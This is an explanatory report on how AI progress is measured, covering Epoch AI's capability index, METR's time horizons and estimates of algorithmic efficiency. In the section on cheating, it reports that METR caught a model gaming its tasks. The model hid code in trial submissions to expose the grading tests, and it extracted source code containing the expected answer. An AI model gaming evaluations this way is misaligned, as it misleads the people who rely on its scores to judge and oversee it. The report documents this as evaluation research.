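Lewis is more doubtful about another assumption, that every benchmark's curve has the same shape apart from being shifted or stretched. Real benchmarks differ. For example, guessing on a multiple-choice test with four options gives a score of about 25%, while a test with errors in its answer key has a ceiling below 100%. If we allow each benchmark its own curve, we can still use the data to rank the models, but not to determine how far apart they are.

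### Epoch AI's case for equal steps

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that in theory a 10-point gain should be equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 or from 140 to 150. In Epoch AI's view, the size of a slope has no meaning on its own, but a change in slope indicates faster or slower progress. Other quantities don't have to change linearly with the ECI. For example, when Epoch AI launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

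That relationship with time horizons is the best evidence that the scale is reasonable. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models that METR had tested to relate capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, then predicted the horizons of the rest. The predictions accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for predictions from individual benchmarks with enough data. A badly distorted index probably wouldn't match a measure based on human working time so closely.

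But the match shows only that equal steps on the ECI correspond to equal percentage gains in time horizon. People can still disagree about which of the two represents capability.

People's impressions give little support to the claim of equal steps. On the paper's scale, GPT-4 was about 0.6 units better than GPT-3, and GPT-5 was about 1 unit better than GPT-4, yet many people found the second improvement less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest this is because there were more notable releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or because GPT-3's value is unreliable, as there is little data from that period. Either explanation could be right, but if the release schedule can so easily distort impressions, they can't confirm that the steps are equal.

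### Did the tests change along with the models?

Designers build benchmarks to distinguish between current models. Lewis's more serious objection is that new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning could have produced the 2024 acceleration.

Suppose models have two skills, recall and reasoning. Until 2024, recall improves by 3 units a year and reasoning by 1. Then developers change their training methods, and recall improves by 1 unit a year and reasoning by 3. An index that always weights the two skills equally rises by 2 units a year. But if newer tests shift the weights to one quarter for recall and three quarters for reasoning, the index rises by 2.5 units a year after 2024. It shows a 25% acceleration only because test designers gave more weight to the skill that was improving faster.

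Lewis found some support for this in the slopes that Epoch AI estimated. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as high, on average, as those of older benchmarks. The slope determines how much capability a given rise in score represents. A rise from 27% to 73% counts as two units of capability if the slope is 1, but only one unit if the slope is 2. If the fit underestimates the newer slopes, it will therefore overstate recent gains.

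He acknowledges that this is far from conclusive. Newer tests may separate models more sharply, in which case the higher slopes are correct and the index accounts for them. Older tests may also have low slopes because most models in the data score too close to the maximum for the tests to separate them.

Epoch AI looked for the same acceleration in three other measures and found it in two, METR's time horizons and an index built from mathematics questions. The third, WeirdML V2, asks models to write code for unusual machine-learning problems, with five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI found no acceleration there, and a single straight line fitted the results best.

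The three measures that sped up aren't three independent confirmations of an acceleration. Most of the tests in the mathematics index are also in the ECI, and only one of Epoch AI's own mathematics benchmarks, MATH Level 5, dates from before 2024, so both indexes went through a similar change of tests. The accelerations also differ in size. Epoch AI found an acceleration of only 40% in METR's time horizons, from October 2024, compared with the 90% in the ECI.

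The exception, WeirdML, can support either side. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained their models for conditions as restrictive as WeirdML's, and points out that there is only about a year of results from before reasoning models. Lewis points out that WeirdML is a single benchmark, so its line wasn't affected by the change of tests that might have bent the others. If Epoch AI is right, the acceleration is real but limited to certain kinds of work, a possibility Epoch AI itself warns about. Models are easy to train on mathematics and programming because computers can check the answers automatically, and progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

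Ho and colleagues tested for a different distortion by comparing benchmarks that leading developers report with benchmarks they don't. If developers were tuning their models to the tests they publish, the models should do better on those. The estimated capabilities were only 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, which is less than three months of progress and could easily be chance. This is reassuring about tuning, but the comparison used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, so it can't show whether tests from before and after 2024 measure different skills.

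A better check on Lewis's objection would be an index with no mathematics or coding in it. If its line still bent upward in 2024, the new reasoning tests could hardly explain the whole bend. Until someone builds such an index, a real acceleration seems more likely than not. Developers adopted a powerful new training method at about that time, and the time horizons, which come from a separate set of tasks, also show a speedup. The size of the acceleration is much less certain.

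As one commenter noted in a reply to Lewis's essay, which they called a valuable contribution, people have found ways to measure and predict in complex situations before. The ECI does predict benchmark scores well, but this doesn't show that its steps are equal, because the logistic curve and the straight line predict those scores almost equally well and give different distances between models.

### What a Rasch model would and would not repair

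The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch proposed a stricter model for human tests, in which every question has the same slope:

probability of a correct answer = σ(C − D)

In this model, the odds of a correct answer are e^(C − D), so one extra unit of capability multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7, on every question. In the ECI's formula, the multiplier depends on the benchmark's slope. It is about 2.7 if the slope is 1 and about 20 if the slope is 3. A Rasch model would give the unit the same meaning on every benchmark, and researchers could test whether the Rasch model fit the data by checking whether the estimated capability gap between two AI models was the same on easy questions as on hard ones.

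AI benchmarks differ widely in their slopes, so researchers would have to discard many of them or write new ones with matching slopes. The index would then contain tests chosen partly for their statistical behaviour, which may not be the tests that matter most.

The index would still measure how well models answer questions. In Lewis's example of the pupils who score 6 and 4 out of 10, the first pupil's odds of a correct answer are 2.25 times the second's (3 to 2 against 2 to 3), but the first pupil isn't necessarily 2.25 times as good at mathematics.

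A Rasch model wouldn't settle whether progress was accelerating, either. If capability rises by one unit a year, the odds of answering any given question correctly multiply by about 2.7 each year. The same progress is a straight line if the graph shows capability and a steepening curve if it shows odds, so someone still has to choose which to plot.

At the other extreme, researchers could assume only that a more capable model is at least as likely as a less capable one to answer each question correctly. This assumption is much easier to believe and would let them keep more of their data, but it would give them only a ranking of the models.

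### Scales based on what a question demands

All of these models infer a test's difficulty from how well AI models do on it. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, instead judge difficulty from the content of the questions. They wrote 18 rubrics for different demands, such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences. Each rubric describes several levels of demand, from none to very high. A language model then used the rubrics to rate every question in a collection of 63 tasks. An AI model's ability on each scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

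Zhou and colleagues applied the scales to 15 language models. The ratings helped them predict whether a model would answer a new question correctly, and these predictions were better than those from the other methods they tried, especially on unfamiliar tasks.

This approach deals with part of Lewis's objection about the choice of tests, because releasing a hundred hard reasoning benchmarks doesn't change what counts as a high demand for reasoning. It also gives each ability its own line on the graph. In the two-skill example, readers would see recall slowing down and reasoning speeding up, whereas the combined index showed only a general acceleration.

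The steps between levels aren't necessarily equal, though, because the rubrics' writers decided where each level begins. Anyone who wanted a single rate of progress would also have to choose weights for the 18 scales. The scales are therefore more useful for finding out which abilities have improved than for measuring how much faster AI is improving overall.

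## Is the length of task an AI can complete a better unit?

Unlike an index point, an hour of work has a meaning outside any test. METR therefore describes a model by its time horizon, the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. METR split off from another AI safety nonprofit in 2023 and gets most of its money from private philanthropies. AI companies give it free computing credits but no money, and according to *How do you measure an AI boom?*, these companies compete to get the longest horizon on its chart.

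### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first collects tasks, mostly in programming and AI research, then pays programmers at least $50 an hour to do them and records how long each task takes. In the examples Lee (2026) gives in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, answering a question about the syntax of a programming language takes a few seconds, speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies takes about eight hours, and fixing the control software of a robot whose wheels slip takes about 30 hours.

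METR then gives AI models the same tasks and scores their work automatically. Finally, it fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t))

Here t is the time people need for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and σ is the logistic function that the ECI also uses. When t equals h, the part in brackets is zero and the model has a 50% chance of success. The slope α sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer.

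Suppose a model has a horizon of one hour and a slope of 0.6 for each doubling in length. The formula gives these chances of success:

| Time people need | 12 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's chance of success | 80% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% |

The horizon measures how long a task takes a person, and the model may finish the same task in five minutes. The model also fails some tasks shorter than its horizon, including a fifth of those that take people 12 minutes.

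METR also publishes 80% horizons. In the example that horizon is 12 minutes, and in general it is

h₈₀ = h₅₀ ÷ 2^(1.39/α).

Slopes vary between models, so the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons varies too, and the two need not double at the same rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Opus 4.5 set a record 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, while its 80% horizon of 27 minutes was about the same as that of older models. The size of the model's apparent advance therefore depends on which horizon is graphed.

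In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a 50% bar leaves out reliability, which he considers the main problem with these models. He also objects that there are no results for 95% or 99%. This is a good reason not to assume that a model with a 16-hour horizon can be trusted with two days' work. A 99% horizon would be hard to measure, though, because if faulty scoring rejected correct answers on 2% of the tasks, even a perfect model would miss the bar.

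### The series and its doubling times

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon, minutes | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74–201 |
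| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 |

All these values predate METR's March 2026 correction, which lowered the estimates for recent models. The estimate for Opus 4.5 fell from 320 minutes to 293, and the estimate for its successor, Opus 4.6, fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12 hours (719 minutes).

The doubling times in the next table also predate the correction. The correction lowered the recent end of the line, so the true doubling times since 2023 and 2024 are probably somewhat longer.

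| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

METR did not retest the earliest models, so the figure of 197 days uses their old values.

Even with a unit as familiar as the minute, changing the tasks had a large effect on the recent trend. The estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, although none of these models had changed. As a result, horizons since 2023 seemed to grow about a quarter faster than they had with the old tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and says it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

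It is also unclear how long the fastest rate will last. *METR time horizons now 10x year* put recent growth at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of computing spending. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Developers could increase spending on it very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, but it can't grow faster than the whole budget forever.

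### Minutes or doublings?

Minutes have a true zero, so we can say that Opus 4.6 completes tasks 2.5 times as long as Opus 4.5 does. But it would be strange to treat equal numbers of minutes as equal amounts of capability. The horizon rose by 426 minutes, from 293 for Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6. By that measure, this one upgrade, between models released a few months apart, would be a greater advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

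The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, but the same thing happened one step earlier. On the old tasks, Opus 4.1 had a horizon of 114 minutes and Opus 4.5 had 289, a gain of 175. It will keep happening with each doubling, because a doubling adds as much as all the growth before it.

The alternative is to count doublings, by taking the logarithm of the horizon. The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is then 1.3 doublings. GPT-2 could complete tasks of about two seconds, so the progress from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5 is about 13 doublings, ten times as much as from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. This fits most people's impressions better, but we shouldn't choose a measure on impressions alone.

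A better argument for doublings comes from how people work. A child can do a multiplication in seconds, a schoolchild may need ten minutes for a problem in algebra, and a doctoral student may need days for a problem in research. The times differ by a factor of many thousands, but few people would say that the research problem is many thousands of times as difficult. Perhaps completion time grows exponentially with difficulty:

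log t = D − A

D is the task's difficulty and A is the ability of the people whom METR times. If we substitute this into METR's formula, we get

P(success) = σ(α([log h + A] − D)).

This is the ECI's formula again, with log h + A as the model's capability. A horizon that doubles every four months would then mean that capability rises by the same amount every four months. The exponential curve would come from how long people take over difficult tasks, and progress in AI itself would be steady.

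Psychologists' data on completion times give this some support. The times people take on a test usually cluster evenly around the average only on a logarithmic scale, and more able people tend to take a constant fraction of the time others need. METR found a similar pattern when several people did the same task. Its engineers also took about a tenth as long as outside contractors on tasks from METR's own code.

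If experts were always ten times as fast as contractors, timing experts instead would divide every horizon by ten and leave the doubling times unchanged. But their advantage may vary with the length of the task. Suppose a short task takes contractors one hour and experts 30 minutes, while a long task takes contractors ten hours and experts one hour. A model that progresses from the short task to the long one has gained 3.3 doublings in contractors' time but only one in experts' time. Doublings are therefore equal steps only if the ratio between the groups' speeds stays the same, and nobody has timed enough experts on long tasks to find out whether it does.

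One reason to take minutes at face value is that employers pay for work by the hour. If a model can take over two-hour jobs instead of one-hour jobs, each successful job saves twice as much labour. Our sense that a mathematician can't be thousands of times better than a child may also be unreliable. We perceive sound roughly logarithmically, so a large increase in its power seems modest to us, and we might perceive ability the same way.

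Still, AI's usefulness hasn't grown in proportion to the length of task it can complete. The longest time horizon rose about fivefold between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5. Over a similar period, the results of METR's trials with software developers went from a 19% slowdown to a speedup of perhaps 20%. It would be hard to argue that AI had become five times as useful to these developers, though part of the shortfall may be because people need time to learn how to use a better model.

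Minutes are therefore a fair unit for the size of job a model can attempt, and doublings seem fairer for the pace of research, even though they have no true zero. METR's tasks run from a few seconds to about 30 hours, a range of roughly 16 doublings, and solving an extra 6% of them adds about one doubling to a model's horizon. This makes a graph of doublings nearly the same as a graph of the percentage of tasks solved, so it depends heavily on the mixture of tasks.

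### Where the short tasks meet the long ones

METR built its suite from separate collections. One, SWAA, consists of single steps in software work that take people seconds, and makes up roughly the easiest quarter of the suite. Most of the rest comes from HCAST, a collection of longer, multi-step tasks. In 2024 the best models' scores passed about 25%, the point where the suite changes from short tasks to long ones, and began to rise faster.

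Steady progress could produce such a bend if the long tasks have a higher slope, meaning that scores on them rise faster for the same gain in capability. METR fits one curve to each model's results on both sets of tasks, so this faster rise could make the measured horizon grow faster.

We expect long tasks to have a higher slope, since a small improvement in each step adds up over many steps. METR's data provide some evidence of this. The original study found a steeper trend when it used HCAST tasks alone. Opus 4.6 also failed a few of the short tasks, and changing those failures to successes shortens its horizon by about 25%, even though better results should lengthen it. This happens because the fitted curve then falls more steeply and reaches 50% at a shorter length, which suggests that one curve doesn't describe both short and long tasks well.

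The change from one set to the other matters because Epoch AI used METR's horizons to check the ECI's acceleration in 2024. If new reasoning tests helped make the ECI's line steeper, the move from short tasks to multi-step ones could have made METR's line steeper at about the same time.

The acceleration could still be real. METR could test the explanation by giving short and long tasks their own slopes, or by fitting HCAST alone to models from before and after 2024. If the trend still accelerated by as much, the join between the task sets could not be the cause. Without such a test, the agreement between the ECI and the time horizons is weak evidence of acceleration.

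### When models outgrew the tasks

As models approach the top of a test, a percentage score flattens, while a time horizon becomes very uncertain because METR can estimate it only if it has tasks that the model usually fails. METR's January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. The lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, and its estimate, then 14.5 hours, had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task might have changed the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours in May, and METR warned that its measurements were noisy at that level, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

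One remedy is to add longer tasks, and *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* called for tasks of 16 hours to five days. But paying one person $50 an hour to do a 160-hour task costs $8,000, and Lee notes that many programmers would have to leave their jobs to take part. The models may also improve faster than METR can write tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher noted that agents had built, though not perfectly, a web browser and a C compiler, which would take people weeks or months. The researcher doubted that colleagues could create enough new software tasks to measure true horizons through the end of 2026.

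Cheating was also a problem. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, Sol hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to mark its work. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

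METR obtained three different horizons for Sol, depending on how it treated these attempts. To see how much the treatment can matter, suppose a model tries 100 eight-hour tasks, solves 40, fails 30 and cheats on 30. Its success rate is 40% if we count cheating as failure, 57% if we leave those tasks out and 70% if we accept the answers. With a slope of 0.6, the corresponding horizons would be 5, 11 and 21 hours. The highest is four times the lowest, a difference equal to eight months of progress if horizons double every four months.

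Counting cheating as failure seems right for someone who wants work done as instructed, but it may understate what the model could do without cheating. Leaving those tasks out assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. METR also says that the wording of its prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the horizon partly depends on the instructions.

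METR has since relied on a wider range of evidence. In September, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 with five tasks, including judging conceptual arguments and attempting a version of the NanoGPT speedrun. Volunteers in the speedrun compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two.

The speedrun is also the basis for an alternative unit, measured in dollars. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. METR estimated that people need about 16 hours, or $2,500, to speed up training by 1%. It let six models spend up to $10,000 each. GPT-5.5 achieved a speedup of about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent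 gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

This unit counts partial progress, and nobody has to spend a month on a task just to show how long it takes. But the human effort behind each 1% is very uncertain, because the figure rests on interviews with two contributors and estimates by an AI model. It is also likely to change as the record falls, since each further 1% may be harder to find than the last.

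### METR's update of November 2026

METR published new measurements on 20 November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models for abilities that matter to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

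In one of the judgement tasks, models had to design new tests of AI. METR staff rated the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The first result is a score of zero, so it can't show how close the models came to a useful design or whether newer models were better than older ones. But it is evidence against assuming that a model with a long horizon in coding can also decide what research to do.

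The difference between coding and judgement is also a problem for the trend line. METR's original tasks were all scored automatically, so the time horizon may have tracked progress on the kind of work that training improves most. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the more creative tests and said much more work was needed.

Kinniment and colleagues also present a new index, the MCI, which they estimate with a separate statistical model. An index can place models on a scale without using minutes, which helps when so few people have done the longest tasks. A change in the MCI's slope needs the same checks as a change in the ECI's.

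### Is real work much harder?

METR has long acknowledged that its tasks differ from ordinary work, and Witkin quotes its list of differences in *Against the METR graph*. For example, the tasks rarely involve limited resources or a penalty for a single mistake, and none involves working with other agents. Witkin also objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people, and he concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers.

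That conclusion goes too far if a model's success on METR's tasks at least rises and falls with its success at work. AI companies have begun to publish data that can test this. In the same month as METR's update, the technology writer Ramez Naam published *The Real World vs the Graphs*, which uses records of how OpenAI and Google use agents in their own research. He calculated 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for failures caused by ambiguous requests, impossible tasks and faulty tools.

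Naam compares these figures with a forecast based on capability indexes, in which the 80% horizon doubles with every five ECI points. The forecast is between six and nine hours, 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. He also argues that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasts implied, so the gap was widening.

Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled programmers who are new to the code, while a company's researchers know their own projects. Naam accepts that experts may be up to ten times as fast, and dividing by ten would leave gaps of about threefold and fourfold. Another part comes from using a forecast. Mythos Preview had the longest 80% horizon on METR's own graph, at four hours, which is 15 times OpenAI's figure and 27 times Google's.

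Naam's claim about growth is more important, because a constant gap would only delay each milestone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates in March and October for tasks in two length ranges. We can draw METR's curve through each month's two rates if we treat the tasks as lasting 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of those ranges.

| Month | Success on 2–4 hour tasks | Success on 4–8 hour tasks | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
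|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 46% | 35% | 133 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than the four-month doubling in METR's chart. The 80% horizon grew by only 30% in seven months. These are rough estimates, especially at 80%, where the curve extends to tasks much shorter than any in the table. But they suggest that Naam is right about the 80% horizon and that his conclusion doesn't hold for the 50% horizon.

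The two can differ so much because the curve became flatter. Agents improved greatly on long tasks, but perhaps some failures have little to do with length. If 15% of requests are impossible because of missing information or broken tools, an agent must complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam adjusts for this, but he had to estimate the size of the adjustment.

Changes in what researchers delegate to agents could also distort the growth rate. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, notes OpenAI's warning that staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. An equal mix of the two would give an average success rate of 52%, which would fall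 to about 39% if researchers switched to three coding tasks for every monitoring task, even if the agents stayed the same.

The results also depend on whether a task completed with human help counts as a success. In OpenAI's earlier data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. A graph that includes such tasks measures what researchers and agents can do together, unlike the rates in the table, which count only what agents did on their own.

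In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Richard Hanania cites Naam in reply to a critic who argued that exponential trends in METR's horizons and the ECI imply very short timelines. OpenAI's data weaken the critic's argument but don't refute it. At 80% reliability, the time horizon of OpenAI's agents would have to grow 33-fold to match the forecast for today's models. That would take about two years if the horizon began to double every five months, and nearly eight years at the rate implied by the table.

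## Can progress be measured by the computing power it saves?

An index or a time horizon shows how much better models have become. Researchers can also measure how much less training compute it takes each year to reach a fixed level of performance. This saving is the usual measure of algorithmic efficiency. For example, GPT-5 beats GPT-4.5 on a range of tests even though OpenAI probably trained it with less compute, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

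FLOP have a true zero, so their ratios are meaningful. If one model needed 9 × 10^24 FLOP to score 50% on a test and a later one needed 3 × 10^24, the later model needed a third as many. Like the time lag between models that reach the same score, this ratio is meaningful even if each point on the test doesn't represent an equal gain in ability, as long as researchers can observe both models at that score. Often they can't, so they have to estimate how many FLOP the older methods would have needed.

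### From chess to language models

In 2013, Katja Grace examined six domains, including chess, Go and the factoring of large numbers, and found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much to progress as better hardware. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021) covers computer science more widely. It reports that in the 1970s researchers discovered 23 new families of algorithms and improved 34% of the families already known. Both rates fell in later decades, perhaps because some algorithms had already reached their theoretical limit.

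In 2020 Hernandez and Brown rebuilt 15 image-recognition models and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, a landmark model from 2012. The compute needed had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months, according to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*. Erdil and Besiroglu later estimated a halving time of nine months for the same kind of task. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the margin of error for that estimate as 4 to 25 months, a range that includes the earlier figure.

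Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues next studied language models in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and used a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of its training data. To account for better algorithms, they adjusted the formula to treat each model as larger, and its data as more plentiful, than they really were, by a percentage that grew every year. They found that the compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold saving each year.

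That calculation assumes that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill objected that this assumption is false and could bias the result in either direction. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho accepts that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than his own study found.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares the original figure with two other estimates, which seem to support it, though less strongly than measurements of training compute would. The first, a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, implies a halving time of 6 months. The second, based on the prices of using models, implies 7.5 months.

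### An estimate from the capability index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses the capability scale behind the ECI to estimate the saving. It relates a model's capability C to its training compute F:

C = k log F + b

The logarithm is natural. k sets how much capability rises with compute when the methods stay the same, and b represents the quality of the methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated k from families of models that Meta had trained with one recipe at several sizes. Their estimates averaged 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units of capability.

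They then subtracted k log F from the capability of each model, which leaves b. Among record-setting models, b rose by 0.297 units a year. To turn this into a saving, we ask how far compute could fall before it cancelled the gain. Capability stays the same if k log(F_old ÷ F_new) = 0.297, so

F_old ÷ F_new = exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

A year's improvement in methods therefore cut the compute needed for a given capability to about a sixth. But this figure changes a lot depending on which family of models k comes from.

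| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly gain in b | Yearly saving | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 times | 2–10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 times | 1–10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 times | 7–50 |

The estimate is so sensitive because k enters the calculation twice. If compute does less for capability, better methods must explain more of each year's gain, and each unit they explain is also equivalent to more compute. We can combine the two steps:

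yearly saving = exp(yearly gain in C ÷ k) ÷ yearly growth in compute.

Record capability rose by 0.55 units a year. If k is 0.168 and the saving is sixfold, training compute must have grown about 4.5-fold a year, which is close to the fivefold growth given in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If compute growth stays at about 4.5-fold and only k changes, the saving is 3.5-fold when k is 0.20 and 22-fold when k is 0.12, which is nearly the range in the table.

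Each family contains only four models. Ho, Denain and colleagues were suspicious of the result from LLaMA 3.1 but found no strong reason to drop it. The method also loses the main advantage of measuring compute at a fixed level, because a straight line between C and log F makes sense only if the steps of the index are equal.

Comparing individual models avoids the formula but can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. Ho points out that a fivefold saving every month would compound to a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year.

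### Why 3 and 60 can both be right

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a government monitored every training run above 10^26 FLOP, then two years later developers could reach the capability of a run at that threshold with about 10^25 FLOP at the lower rate, or about 3 × 10^22 at the higher one.

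Part of the difference comes from the performance level researchers hold fixed. The table shows an imaginary old method that levels off at 75% however long it trains, and a new method that doesn't.

| Score | Compute with old method | Compute with new method | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10^18 FLOP | 5 × 10^17 FLOP | 2 times |
| 70% | 10^19 FLOP | 2 × 10^18 FLOP | 5 times |
| 80% | never reaches it | 10^19 FLOP | no finite number |

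All three rows compare the same two methods, but the measured improvement depends on the target. An easy target makes the improvement look small, because the old method can reach it with a little more compute. If the target is hard enough, all the progress is attributed to the new method. Epoch AI criticized the image-recognition study for this, since it used AlexNet's performance as its only target.

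The estimates also differ in whether they measure progress at the frontier or among the models catching up with it. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) draws a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that needed the least compute for their ability. It finds that the compute needed to reach a given ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. These models matched what larger ones could already do, and the figure includes gains from post-training, the further training that turns a predictor of text into an assistant or a reasoning model. The threefold estimate covers an earlier period and focuses on pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from a large body of text.

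Catching up is easier partly because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of a model called BERT with 3% of the training compute. This apparent 33-fold saving excludes the compute used to train BERT. Including it brings the total to 103% of what BERT took. Distillation reduces the compute needed to copy an existing ability but doesn't necessarily reduce the compute needed to reach the next one, so Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models.

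*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found a similar contrast. Training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold among the highest-scoring models, far more than the estimated savings from better methods. Better methods mattered much more for the smallest models that reached a given score. A regulator worried about who could soon copy a dangerous model needs the catch-up rate. Using that rate instead of the frontier rate to forecast the next record would overestimate progress.

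Gains from better data can also be mistaken for gains from better algorithms. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han trained small models, using up to 10^19 FLOP, on combinations of published model recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Replacing the 2019 data with the 2025 data cut the computing power needed for the same performance on a set of fairly easy tests by a factor of 12, while replacing the model recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. Multiplying the two would give a factor of 44, but the joint rate they measured, 1.57 times a year, compounds to only about 15 over the six years. Measuring improvements separately and multiplying the savings can therefore exaggerate the total.

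Ho's own best guess, including post-training, is that efficiency grows about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50 times. At that rate, the methods behind DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as those behind GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. He finds this hard to believe, since the two models are fairly similar in design, and suspects that better data and larger training runs explain much of the apparent saving.

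### Savings that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested where the savings came from. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one recent improvement at a time with its older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most of the improvements each cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Combined with the move to the transformer from the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, the improvements cut it by a factor of 7.9. Adding published estimates for changes they hadn't tested left the total below 100, whereas the 2024 study of language models had implied a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

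The experiments used tiny amounts of compute, and some savings grow with scale. A model's error usually falls towards a floor as a power of its compute:

error = floor + a × F^(−α)

If two methods have the same exponent α, the better one saves the same fraction of compute at every scale. If the new method has a higher exponent, the factor by which it reduces compute grows in proportion to F^(1 − α_old/α_new), where F is the compute the old method uses. With an old exponent of 0.075 and a new one of 0.100, this factor grows as the fourth root of F, so a method that cuts compute tenfold when F is 10^18 FLOP cuts it a hundredfold when F is 10^22.

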